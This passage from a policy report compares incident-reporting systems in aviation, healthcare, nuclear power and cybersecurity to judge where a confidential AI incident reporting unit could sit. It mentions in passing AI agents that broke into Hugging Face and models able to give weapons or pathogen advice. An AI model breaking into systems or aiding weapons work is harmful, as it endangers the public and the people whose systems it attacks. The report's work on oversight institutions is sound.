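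The FAA states that confidentiality has not been breached under NASA's management. This is probably the system's most important achievement, because one leaked name could have undone years of work to reassure reporters.

The benefits to safety are harder to measure. NASA says its reports had considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. It also links the system to the development of crew training that encourages junior pilots to challenge their captain. These claims about particular changes are plausible, but NASA concedes in its newsletter that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

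### Denmark keeps the reports with the regulator

Denmark is the most useful comparison because it increased reporting without moving reports away from the regulator. Its troubles began in 1997, when the freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports. Christensen (2007), writing from inside the authority in *Learning from Incidents*, says that airlines complained, accident investigators stopped sharing additional information, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

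Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. Since then, aviation staff have had to report safety problems and can be fined if they do not. In return, the authorities cannot prosecute people on the basis of their own reports or disclose the contents. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that the reporter must file within 72 hours and that the immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. An official who breaches confidentiality commits an offence.

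Reporting rose quickly after Denmark's reform. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records an increase of more than 75% in reports about flight operations over the first two years, and a total of 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Air traffic controllers had filed about 15 reports a year before the reform and filed more than 900 in the first year after it, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists.

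Denmark also has some evidence about safety itself. The reports drew attention to runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it should not. The authority ran a campaign in autumn 2002 and found that the problem was mainly in leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Recorded incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The rise may reflect better reporting. The fall is more encouraging because Denmark was still receiving about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year. Part of the fall could still be due to chance or a change in how much people flew at that airport.

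In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where an airliner had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court found some fault but imposed no punishment. Even so, controllers' reports fell by 50%, according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon.

Some regulators have tried separating staff within a single agency. In the early 2000s, the British aviation authority had reports processed by a department that did not regulate anyone. New Zealand's authority separated its safety investigators from its enforcement staff and promised to pass reports to enforcement only in cases of recklessness. But the country's aviation law still made ordinary carelessness an offence, and the authority believed that this was why many people hesitated to report despite its promise, according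 to GAIN Working Group E.

### How accident investigators differ

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) describes an independent agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. The agency cannot order airlines or the FAA to make those changes. NASA's reporting system also lacks that power, but otherwise the two do almost opposite jobs.

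NASA accepts thousands of reports of minor incidents without verifying them and keeps the reporters' identities confidential. The NTSB investigates a small number of serious events, demands the evidence, tests it and publishes detailed findings. After Flight 514, it read the flight recorders, questioned FAA witnesses at a public hearing and contradicted them in its report. Confidentiality would have achieved little because nobody needed an incentive to report the crash, and it would have kept the families and other airlines from learning what happened.

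While NASA's independence from the FAA is meant to encourage pilots to talk to it, the NTSB's is meant to let it criticise the FAA. An investigator inside the FAA would have found it much harder to name the agency's own inaction as a contributing factor. An AI reporting unit that also investigated major incidents would have to both encourage companies to report and be free to criticise the regulator. Companies might hesitate to tell the unit about a near miss if the same people could later write a public report on their failures.

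### Patient safety in the United States and England

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 to give American hospitals a confidential reporting channel similar to aviation's. Hospitals can send reports of errors and near misses to a Patient Safety Organization, which analyses them and advises the hospital. The federal health department certifies and lists these organisations, and its rules exclude bodies that license or regulate healthcare providers. Material that a hospital prepares for one of these organisations is generally confidential, and courts and regulators normally cannot demand it.

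Many hospitals stayed out because participation is voluntary. In 2019, the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, worked with a Patient Safety Organization. Of these, 80% said that its feedback had helped prevent future safety events, though this is the opinion of hospitals that had chosen to take part. The system also does not show how often patients are harmed nationally. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had left some incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare.

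Patients who sued hospitals soon tested the legal protection. State law often requires hospitals to keep records of serious errors, and hospitals argued that these records became privileged once they entered the Patient Safety Organization's system. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court refused to protect an incident report that state rules required the hospital to create. Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), holding that the federal act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse medical incidents. Hospitals and pharmacies have also won some cases. In 2012, an Illinois appeals court let the pharmacy chain Walgreens withhold reports of medication errors from a state regulator.

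An AI developer would face the same problem if it had to report an incident to a state and also described it voluntarily to a separate unit. Unless the law clearly distinguished the mandatory report from the voluntary one, the company could not know whether its more candid account was protected until a court decided.

The Health and Care Act 2022 created England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023. It investigates risks to patients across the health service and does not assign blame or liability. It can compel people to answer questions, but under "safe space" protections it generally may not disclose what they say, and an investigator who does so without authority commits an offence. The body can still pass on information to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients, and the High Court can order disclosure if it decides that the interests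 of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations.

This body is closer to the NTSB than to NASA's system, since its investigators choose a small number of subjects and publish their findings. It is too new to show whether legal protection makes doctors and nurses more candid. Its independence is also less secure than its confidentiality, because a reorganisation can end a reporting body's separation for reasons that have little to do with whether separation worked. In July 2025, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving its work into a distinct branch of the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England.

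### Nuclear plants inspect each other

The nuclear industry missed a warning much as aviation had before Flight 514. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and they recovered. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged colleagues to warn other plants with the same design, but the warning never went out. In March 1979, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

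Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year and still fund it. All operators of commercial US reactors belong to it. INPO collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and sends the lessons to other plants. Its teams, which include staff from rival plants, also inspect each site about every two years and give it a confidential grade. The chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

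INPO is separate from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but does not replace it. Plants must still report serious events to the commission, in some cases within an hour, and the commission publishes many of these reports. The commission can also fine a company or shut down a reactor. INPO can push for standards above the legal minimum and discuss weaknesses that break no rule.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO has depended on the regulator's power. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without getting adequate changes. In March 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's peer pressure succeeded only after the shutdown, when INPO took its criticism to the owner's board of directors and the company's top executives left.

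Two overseers can both miss a problem. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years while both the regulator and INPO oversaw the plant.

INPO's members are companies, and few enough to know each other, so in that respect it resembles an AI reporting body more closely than NASA's system does. They also share a strong interest in preventing accidents, since one meltdown can turn the public against every reactor. AI developers may have a similar interest after the events of 2026. But most American electricity companies in 1979 held local monopolies, so a utility that admitted a weakness did not lose customers to the ones that heard about it. An AI developer that did the same could lose customers and its technical lead.

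### What the record supports

Report counts are a poor measure of safety. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. The drop is not evidence of a change in pilots' trust in NASA or in the safety of each flight. More reports can mean more danger, more flying or more candour, and analysts need other evidence to tell these apart. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter and business aviation, reached a similar conclusion about its members' reports, which it could use to identify where risk was concentrated but not to measure how much it had changed.

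It is also hard to credit separation with the growth in reporting, because countries usually changed several things at once.

| Event | What changed | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| FAA programme, 1975 | The regulator promised confidentiality and no punishment | Little success, according to Aero Crew News |
| Move to NASA, 1976 | An agency with no enforcement role received the reports and protected names | About 400 a month at first |
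| Danish disclosure, 1997 | The public could obtain the contents of reports | Half the 1996 level by 1998 |
| Dutch prosecution, after 1998 | Prosecutors took controllers to court | Controllers' reports fell by 50% |
| Danish reform, 2001 | Reporting became compulsory, confidential and free of punishment | Flight reports rose by more than 75% |

Only the move to NASA gave the reports to a different agency, and that case offers the weakest comparison. There is better evidence that confidentiality and protection from punishment matter, because reporting fell sharply when people lost either one. Reporting in Denmark then recovered without a separate body. Pilots also use voluntary FAA programmes in which the agency's own inspectors review reports with airlines and unions. Separation may still have helped in 1975 by making the FAA's promise believable, which matters most where people do not yet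 trust the regulator.

Aviation's experience applies better to AI employees than to AI companies. A pilot files as an individual, has a licence to protect and is one of a great many people who could have written the same report. An engineer at an AI developer has no licence for the government to suspend and is more likely to fear their employer. A company could gain from a waiver of fines, but it might not meet the FAA's conditions for long, because a developer that runs thousands of agents could easily break a rule more than once in five years.

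The small number of AI developers also affects how a reporting unit would have to work. NASA can leave individual reports unchecked partly because it receives so many, and a hazard that several crews describe is probably real. An AI unit might receive a few dozen serious reports a year from a handful of companies, each with reasons to present events favourably. It would have to question engineers and examine logs, which is closer to what the NTSB does. It would also need legal protection for its reports, since removing names would often not hide their source.

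Some proposals that borrow from aviation leave out the restriction that made NASA trustworthy. NASA sends named reports to enforcement agencies only when they concern crimes or accidents, and pilots know this before they file. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposed a voluntary AI incident hub at NIST because NIST does not enforce rules and could be a neutral third party like NASA. The hub would guarantee confidentiality for sensitive details, but its staff could also share relevant incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to "minimize retribution".

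## What cybersecurity reporting shows about separation and its limits

Cybersecurity resembles AI more closely than aviation does. Most reports come from companies, and a report can do damage because a description of an unrepaired flaw is as useful to an attacker as to the engineer who has to fix it. Anyone who files a report therefore has to worry that a regulator may use it against them, and that the recipient, or someone who steals it from the recipient, may use it against others. Separating the recipient from the regulator reduces only the risk from the regulator.

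The main recipients differ in who runs them and in what they may do with a report.

| Recipient | Who runs it | Must companies report? | What it may do with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center (US) | Carnegie Mellon University, largely with federal money | No | Contact the software's makers, then publish |
| Threat-indicator exchange (US) | CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | No | Pass it to agencies and participants, with limits on regulatory use |
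| Incident reports under the 2022 law (US) | CISA | Yes, once the final rule takes effect | Warn others, with limits on regulatory use |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Generally no | Help the victim and warn others, but tell the data-protection regulator only with consent |
| National response teams (EU) | Each member state | Yes, in important sectors | Help the victim, warn others and work with the regulator |
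| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (China) | The ministry | Yes, within 48 hours | Share it with the police and other state bodies |

### A coordinator at a university

The CERT Coordination Center is the closest example of a reporting unit outside government. The Pentagon's research agency set it up at Carnegie Mellon in 1988, after the Morris worm disrupted thousands of computers on the internet and the people trying to stop it had no agreed way to reach each other. It belongs to the university's Software Engineering Institute, which depends heavily on federal money but is not a government office.

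The centre cannot fine a software company or order it to repair anything. Companies respond partly because the centre normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch is ready. This threat would be much weaker for AI. A developer that ignored a report that its model could help someone make a pathogen would know that publishing the details would hurt the public far more than it would hurt the company.

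Being at a university also did not protect the institute's data from the police. In 2014 its researchers ran an experiment that unmasked some users of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, and investigators subpoenaed the results. A federal judge in Seattle confirmed this in 2016, in the case of a man accused of helping to run the drug market Silk Road 2.0. The data came from the institute's own research, not from a confidential report, but without a special law investigators could subpoena either. An AI unit at a university would therefore need both a legal means of making developers respond and legal protection against subpoenas.

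### The 2015 act

Congress provided part of that legal help in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious website or a description of a software flaw. Companies may share these with each other and with the government after removing personal information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists what they get in return, including protection from lawsuits over the sharing and exemptions from antitrust and public-records laws.

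The act also bars federal, state and local bodies from using a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. Regulators may still draw on indicators when they write cybersecurity rules, and prosecutors may use them in cases of espionage, identity theft, theft of trade secrets and serious threats to life. Companies must still meet their other reporting duties, such as any duty a bank has to tell its regulator about an attack.

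Congress was concerned about intelligence agencies as well as regulators. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, receives the indicators. The president may add a second receiving agency, but the U.S. Code excludes the Defense Department and the NSA. This restriction has limited effect because Homeland Security must quickly pass the indicators to several agencies, including the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. A similar rule for AI would prevent developers' reports from going first to the Department of War, where Emil Michael is designing the federal process, but the department could still receive them later.

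Only some AI reports would qualify for the act's protections, which apply to information shared to protect an information system. Evidence about the agents that broke into Hugging Face probably would qualify, but evidence that a model can help design a virus would not. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he thinks one could argue that the existing wording covers much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

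### Protections that keep expiring

Congress gave the act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until the end of January 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse. More short extensions and lapses followed, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a stopgap spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend the act again.

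Few people in Congress object to the act itself. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, describes a letter from 35 business groups asking for a ten-year renewal. The House included one in its defence bill, but the Senate did not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, objects to CISA's past work on disinformation and will support a long renewal only if it comes with limits on how officials deal with social media companies. Senator Gary Peters has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the act, which is also called CISA. Whether or not Paul's complaint is justified, the agency's work on disinformation has put the act's legal protections for information sharing at risk.

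Before the first lapse, WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) reported that some congressional staff expected sharing to fall by as much as 80%. Daniel told Roll Call a year later that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The 80% figure was a guess by people who wanted a bill passed or at least knew the argument for it. Daniel is closer to the facts, but the members of an established sharing group are the companies least likely to stop sharing.

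The White House is now trying to increase sharing through the regulators themselves. On 7 December it told them to review their policies and encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Companies may be slow to respond if the law that protects them could expire within days. The protections for reports to an AI unit should therefore have no expiry date, or at least continue to cover every report filed while they were in force.

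### The exchange that participants left

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme is the part of the 2015 act that comes closest to a reporting unit. Participants join for free and connect their computers to a government server, which sends them threat indicators in real time and accepts indicators from them. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

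| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The act's protections were in force in every one of these years, so their absence cannot explain the fall.

The inspector general had already examined the decline in a September 2024 report, which The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* summarises. The volume of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into the exchange. CISA had also stopped promoting the programme in May 2022 and never explained why. At least one major organisation learned of the exchange only through its own research.

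The recovery in 2024 depended heavily on a single cybersecurity company, which joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. An earlier review, DHS OIG (2022), found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information it shared. A list of suspicious addresses is of little use to a defender without some explanation of who is using them and how.

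The act itself may encourage companies to receive indicators without sharing any, because it does not allow the government to make sharing a condition of receiving them. This keeps the programme voluntary, but a company loses no access if it doesn't contribute. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, all from the private sector. They found the exchange useful, but people who answer a survey about a service are usually the ones who use it.

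The protections may still have helped. Participation might have been lower without them, and the figures leave out what companies share under the act through private groups. But legal protection did not keep people contributing once the service deteriorated. An AI unit would depend on perhaps half a dozen large developers and could lose most of its reports if one left, so it would need staff who talk to each of them regularly and send back warnings they can use.

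### A duty to report that has not begun

In 2022 Congress decided that voluntary sharing left the government knowing too little about past attacks, so it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies in sectors such as energy, healthcare and finance to report to CISA. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the deadlines as 72 hours after a company reasonably believes a serious incident has occurred and 24 hours after it pays a ransom.

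The reporting duty cannot begin until CISA issues a final rule. CISA estimated that its April 2024 draft would cover about 316,000 organisations. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, less paperwork and closer alignment with other federal rules. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

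The law partly separates reporting from enforcement. CISA does not regulate most of the companies that would report to it. Regulators generally may not use a report to take action against the company that filed it, unless they have agreed to let reports to CISA satisfy their own reporting rules. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, and plaintiffs cannot use them as evidence. But if CISA believes a company has hidden an incident, it can ask for information and then issue a subpoena. It may give what it learns from the subpoena to a regulator or the Justice Department for enforcement.

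A company that reports therefore gets protection, and one that waits for a subpoena can lose it. This lets a single agency encourage reporting without becoming a regulator, since somebody else imposes any penalty. Nobody knows yet whether the arrangement works, because CISA has never applied it. An AI law could copy it but should put the definitions and deadlines in the statute, since more than four years of rulemaking have not yet produced any mandatory reports from private companies.

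### Britain's promise not to tell the regulator

A British company that loses personal data must generally tell the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), within 72 hours. The ICO can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The company may also want help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has better engineers and cannot fine anyone. Lawyers had reason to advise against asking the NCSC for help if the ICO might hear about it.

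The two bodies dealt with this in a September 2023 memorandum. The NCSC said it would not pass information about an organisation to the ICO without the organisation's consent. The ICO said it would recognise meaningful engagement with the NCSC when calculating fines.

In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced, a supplier of software to the health service, £3.07 million over a ransomware attack, down from the £6.09 million it had originally proposed. The ICO cited the company's engagement with the NCSC, the police and the health service among its reasons for the reduction. Advanced also agreed to settle without an appeal, so it is impossible to say how much its engagement with the NCSC reduced the fine, but other companies could see that it had helped.

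The memorandum is not law, and either side could abandon it. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require companies providing essential services to send serious incident reports to their regulator and the NCSC at the same time. For those incidents, the NCSC's discretion would matter much less, because the sector regulator would have the report anyway. Reports of smaller incidents and requests for advice would still depend on companies trusting the NCSC. An AI regulator could support a separate unit in the same way, by announcing that early and candid contact with the unit will reduce any later fine.

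### Response teams and regulators in the EU

The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, assigns support and supervision to different bodies. National response teams help victims and circulate warnings, while "competent authorities" supervise companies and can fine the most important ones up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

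A company in a covered sector must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. Each country decides whether these reports go to the response team or to the authority, and it can put both in one agency. The directive's preamble suggests that such an agency might separate the two functions so that companies trust the response team, but the directive does not require it.

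The separation is therefore mainly a division of labour. It gives victims a contact who is not there to inspect them, but does little to keep a report from the regulator. The directive offers some protection: notifying must not in itself increase a company's liability, and voluntary reports, including those of near misses, must not create obligations that the company would not otherwise have had. These protections are narrower than a ban on using reports for enforcement, because the regulator can still act on the underlying failure.

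Twenty-seven countries are applying the same duty through differently arranged bodies, so researchers could eventually compare whether companies report more readily where the response team is separate from the regulator. They would have to allow for differences in fines and in how many incidents each country has. Whatever the arrangement, the directive requires the recipient of an early warning to reply, within 24 hours if possible, and to offer advice if the company asks for it. A similar duty on an AI reporting unit would give a developer dealing with an incident a practical reason to report early.

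### When the recipient wants to use the flaw

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence. A company that tells the NCSC about an unrepaired flaw is telling an agency that might have a use for it, and separating the NCSC from the regulator does not change that. GCHQ says it starts from the position that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest, but it reserves the right to keep some secret.

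China has gone much further. Since September 2021, it has required companies that supply network products there to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, often before they have a patch. The rules also restrict researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because an Alibaba engineer had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, to its volunteer maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

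*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traces where the reports go. The ministry shares them with China's national response team, whose partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Two other partners, a university and a security company, have histories of working with military hackers. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and that this probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rule.

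Neither source traces a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Microsoft's evidence is mostly about timing, and Chinese groups were skilled at finding flaws well before 2021. Cary and Del Rosso show that intelligence officers have access to the reports, but not what they do with them. Still, it would be surprising if an intelligence service received a steady supply of unpatched flaws and never used one. A foreign company can't check, so it has to assume that some of the flaws it reports will be used in attacks.

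The United States makes this choice through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When a government agency discovers or acquires a flaw that a product's maker doesn't know about, representatives of several departments and agencies decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for intelligence, military or police use. They include the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments as well as the intelligence agencies, and the NSA provides the secretariat. The White House's 2017 charter for the process says the government should disclose a flaw unless there is a strong reason not to.

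Outsiders can't easily judge whether it does. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said the government released 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 it had decided to keep in an earlier year. The Office did not say how many flaws the government kept, so the 39 could be nearly all the flaws it considered or a small fraction of them.

The NSA's handling of one Windows flaw shows how secrecy can do harm. The agency reportedly used the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that its attack tools had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world, forcing British hospitals to cancel appointments and turn away ambulances. Many organisations had not yet installed the patch, and they would have had much longer to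 do so if the NSA had told Microsoft earlier.

A dangerous AI capability creates a similar temptation. An intelligence agency that learns a model can break into well-defended networks may want access to the model more than it wants the networks repaired, and could ask the reporting unit to delay its warnings. The unit also has good reasons to consult intelligence agencies, which may know whether a foreign government has the same capability. The law could let the unit consult them for defence but forbid it to submit a report to any process that might keep the danger secret for offensive use.

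### A central store as a target

An organisation that receives reports with good intentions can still fail to keep them secure. Critics raised this objection throughout the EU Cyber Resilience Act's passage through the legislature. Since 11 September 2026, the act has required makers of digital products, from routers to phone apps, to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. The maker must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, further information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go through one platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

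In October 2023, while the law was still under negotiation, more than 50 security specialists and executives wrote an open letter against this duty. They argued that dozens of government agencies would have access to a live database of software with unrepaired flaws, which would attract thieves and could tempt the agencies to exploit the flaws themselves. They wanted an explicit ban on using or sharing the reports for intelligence, surveillance or offensive purposes, and more time for makers to fix a flaw before having to report it.

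The final law kept the 24-hour deadline. The deadline applies only to flaws that somebody is already exploiting, so at least one attacker knows about each flaw before the report arrives, though thousands of others may not. A response team can delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries for good security reasons, and in exceptional cases ENISA initially receives only general information. The reporting duty is too new to show whether these precautions are enough.

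Intruders have broken into systems that hold sensitive security information before. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that an intruder had used a stolen password to read confidential entries in its database of software faults, including entries on 53 severe flaws. Most of these were already fixed by then, but Mozilla believed that the intruder had used at least one to attack Firefox users. Early in 2024 hackers got into two systems at CISA, a US government agency, including one that held chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had taken the data, though it could not rule out that they had accessed it.

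In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, built on the same platform, for incident reports under several laws, including NIS2 and data-protection law. This would reduce duplicate reports, but it would also mean that a single breach could expose more information.

A stolen report stays dangerous for longer in AI than in cybersecurity, because often no patch can make it worthless. A method of getting weapons advice from a model that people have already downloaded could remain useful for years. The reporting unit would also hold reports from all the leading developers, so one break-in could reveal which models could do what and how each company's safeguards failed. The unit should therefore store a description of each danger and a way to contact the finder, and leave the working method with the finder unless defenders need it.

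### A review board without members

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cyber incidents, much as the NTSB investigates air accidents, and published what it learned. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year with members from government and private companies. The board did not collect ordinary reports, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

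The board was nevertheless willing to criticise a powerful company. In 2024 it reviewed an intrusion in which hackers linked to China had read senior US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft cooperated with the review, which concluded that the intrusion was preventable and called the company's security culture inadequate. Critics had doubted that a board that included people from technology companies could be so blunt about one of them, and thought it would do better if it had the power to demand evidence.

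By the end of 2024, the board had begun investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that had broken into the networks of several large American telephone companies. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including the board. The department said it was preventing a misuse of resources and that former members could reapply. The investigation stopped while the companies were still trying to remove the intruders.

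Dismissing the board's members required no approval from a court or legislature, because the board existed only under an executive order and its members had no protected terms. The order applied to every advisory committee in the department, so it was not necessarily a judgment on the board's work. Even so, companies and witnesses who had spoken to the board in confidence no longer knew who would read the files. A statute should establish an AI unit, fix its leaders' terms and specify who holds its records, so that a new administration cannot remove its leaders in a day.

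## Choosing where the unit sits

The Cyber Safety Review Board had expert members and was willing to criticise a powerful company, but a single order removed all its members because no statute protected the board. Most possible hosts for an AI reporting unit have a serious weakness. Setting the requirements for a host before considering candidates makes those weaknesses easier to see and makes it harder to give the job to whichever agency has money or influence that year.

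### What a host has to provide

The 2024 proposal wanted a coordinator with technical expertise, good relationships with agencies and companies, impartiality and very strong information security. A unit could have all of these and still lose its funding or its leaders. The experience of aviation, medicine and cybersecurity suggests a longer list:

1. No enforcement power. The host cannot fine a developer or order it to change a model.
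2. Technical skill. Staff can tell whether a test result shows a new danger or a badly designed test.
3. Clearance and secure storage. Some staff can read classified intelligence, and the reports are hard to steal.
4. Trust of developers. Engineers and company lawyers believe the host will keep its promises. Employees and outside researchers need to believe it too.
5. Reach to defenders. The host knows whom to call at a hospital network, a DNA manufacturer or a rival developer, and they answer.
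6. Stable funding. The money is secure for several years and does not depend on the developers' goodwill.
7. Protection from political dismissal. A minister or president cannot remove the unit's head over an unwelcome warning.
8. Public accountability. Outsiders can find out how many reports arrived and how quickly warnings went out, without reading the reports.

Some of the criteria for choosing where the unit sits conflict. The public will find it harder to check a unit that handles secrets, and a unit that recruits from AI companies may become more skilled but less impartial.

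A host's other work is a better guide to whether the unit should sit there than its current budget. A legislature can provide money and secure computers and fix the term of the unit's head, but it can do much less about the host's other work. If the host also collects intelligence, awards contracts or investigates fraud, people will worry about that work regardless of the unit's own rules.

### How the 2024 shortlist has aged

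The 2024 proposal listed four possible homes in the US government and gave reasons for choosing each. Some of those reasons no longer hold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security received reports on dual-use capabilities until Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The bureau also enforces export controls, which can cover information about weapons. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, points out that a laboratory can face civil and criminal liability for passing on controlled findings, so staying silent may be safer. A developer that reported such a finding to the bureau might be admitting an offence to the agency that enforces the controls.

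CISA had experience sharing information about cyber threats with companies, and its parent department could meet with them privately under an exemption from the law on open advisory committees. The department abolished the main council that used this exemption in March 2025. The case for the Energy Department rested on its nuclear expertise and the classified test facilities at its national laboratories. That case has held up best, though it covers only some of the dangers.

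The remaining candidate was the US AI Safety Institute, listed below under technical agencies. It has changed its name twice and its position in government at least once. The ratings are judgements about each kind of host as it is today or as it would probably be at the start.

| Host | No enforcement | Skill | Secure handling | Developers' trust | Reach | Funding | Safe from dismissal | Public accountability |
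|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office inside a regulator, with use limits | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
| Technical agency | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Cybersecurity agency | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Intelligence-linked fusion centre | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| New statutory board | Good | Poor at first | Poor at first | Fair | Poor at first | Fair | Good | Good |
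| University or contract laboratory | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Industry body | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor |

An office inside a regulator can do better than its first rating suggests, as Denmark's aviation reform showed. However, a company with a large legal department may want more reassurance than a pilot does. A cybersecurity agency is the best choice for reports about software, but a poor choice for reports about a model that can help design a biological virus.

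### Technical agencies

An agency that tests AI models but cannot punish anyone seems like the natural place for the reporting unit. In the United States, that agency is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the AI Safety Institute and, from 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of NIST, which writes standards but does not enforce rules.

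*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes how little that position has protected the centre. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre stopped publishing its findings on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

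Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had already described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. The three would answer to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

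Some people think the move could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence would help, because a unit that no senior official listens to will struggle to get other agencies to act on a warning. But a company reporting to CAISSI can no longer tell who in the White House will read the report. A researcher with a damaging finding about a politically favoured company has even more reason to hesitate.

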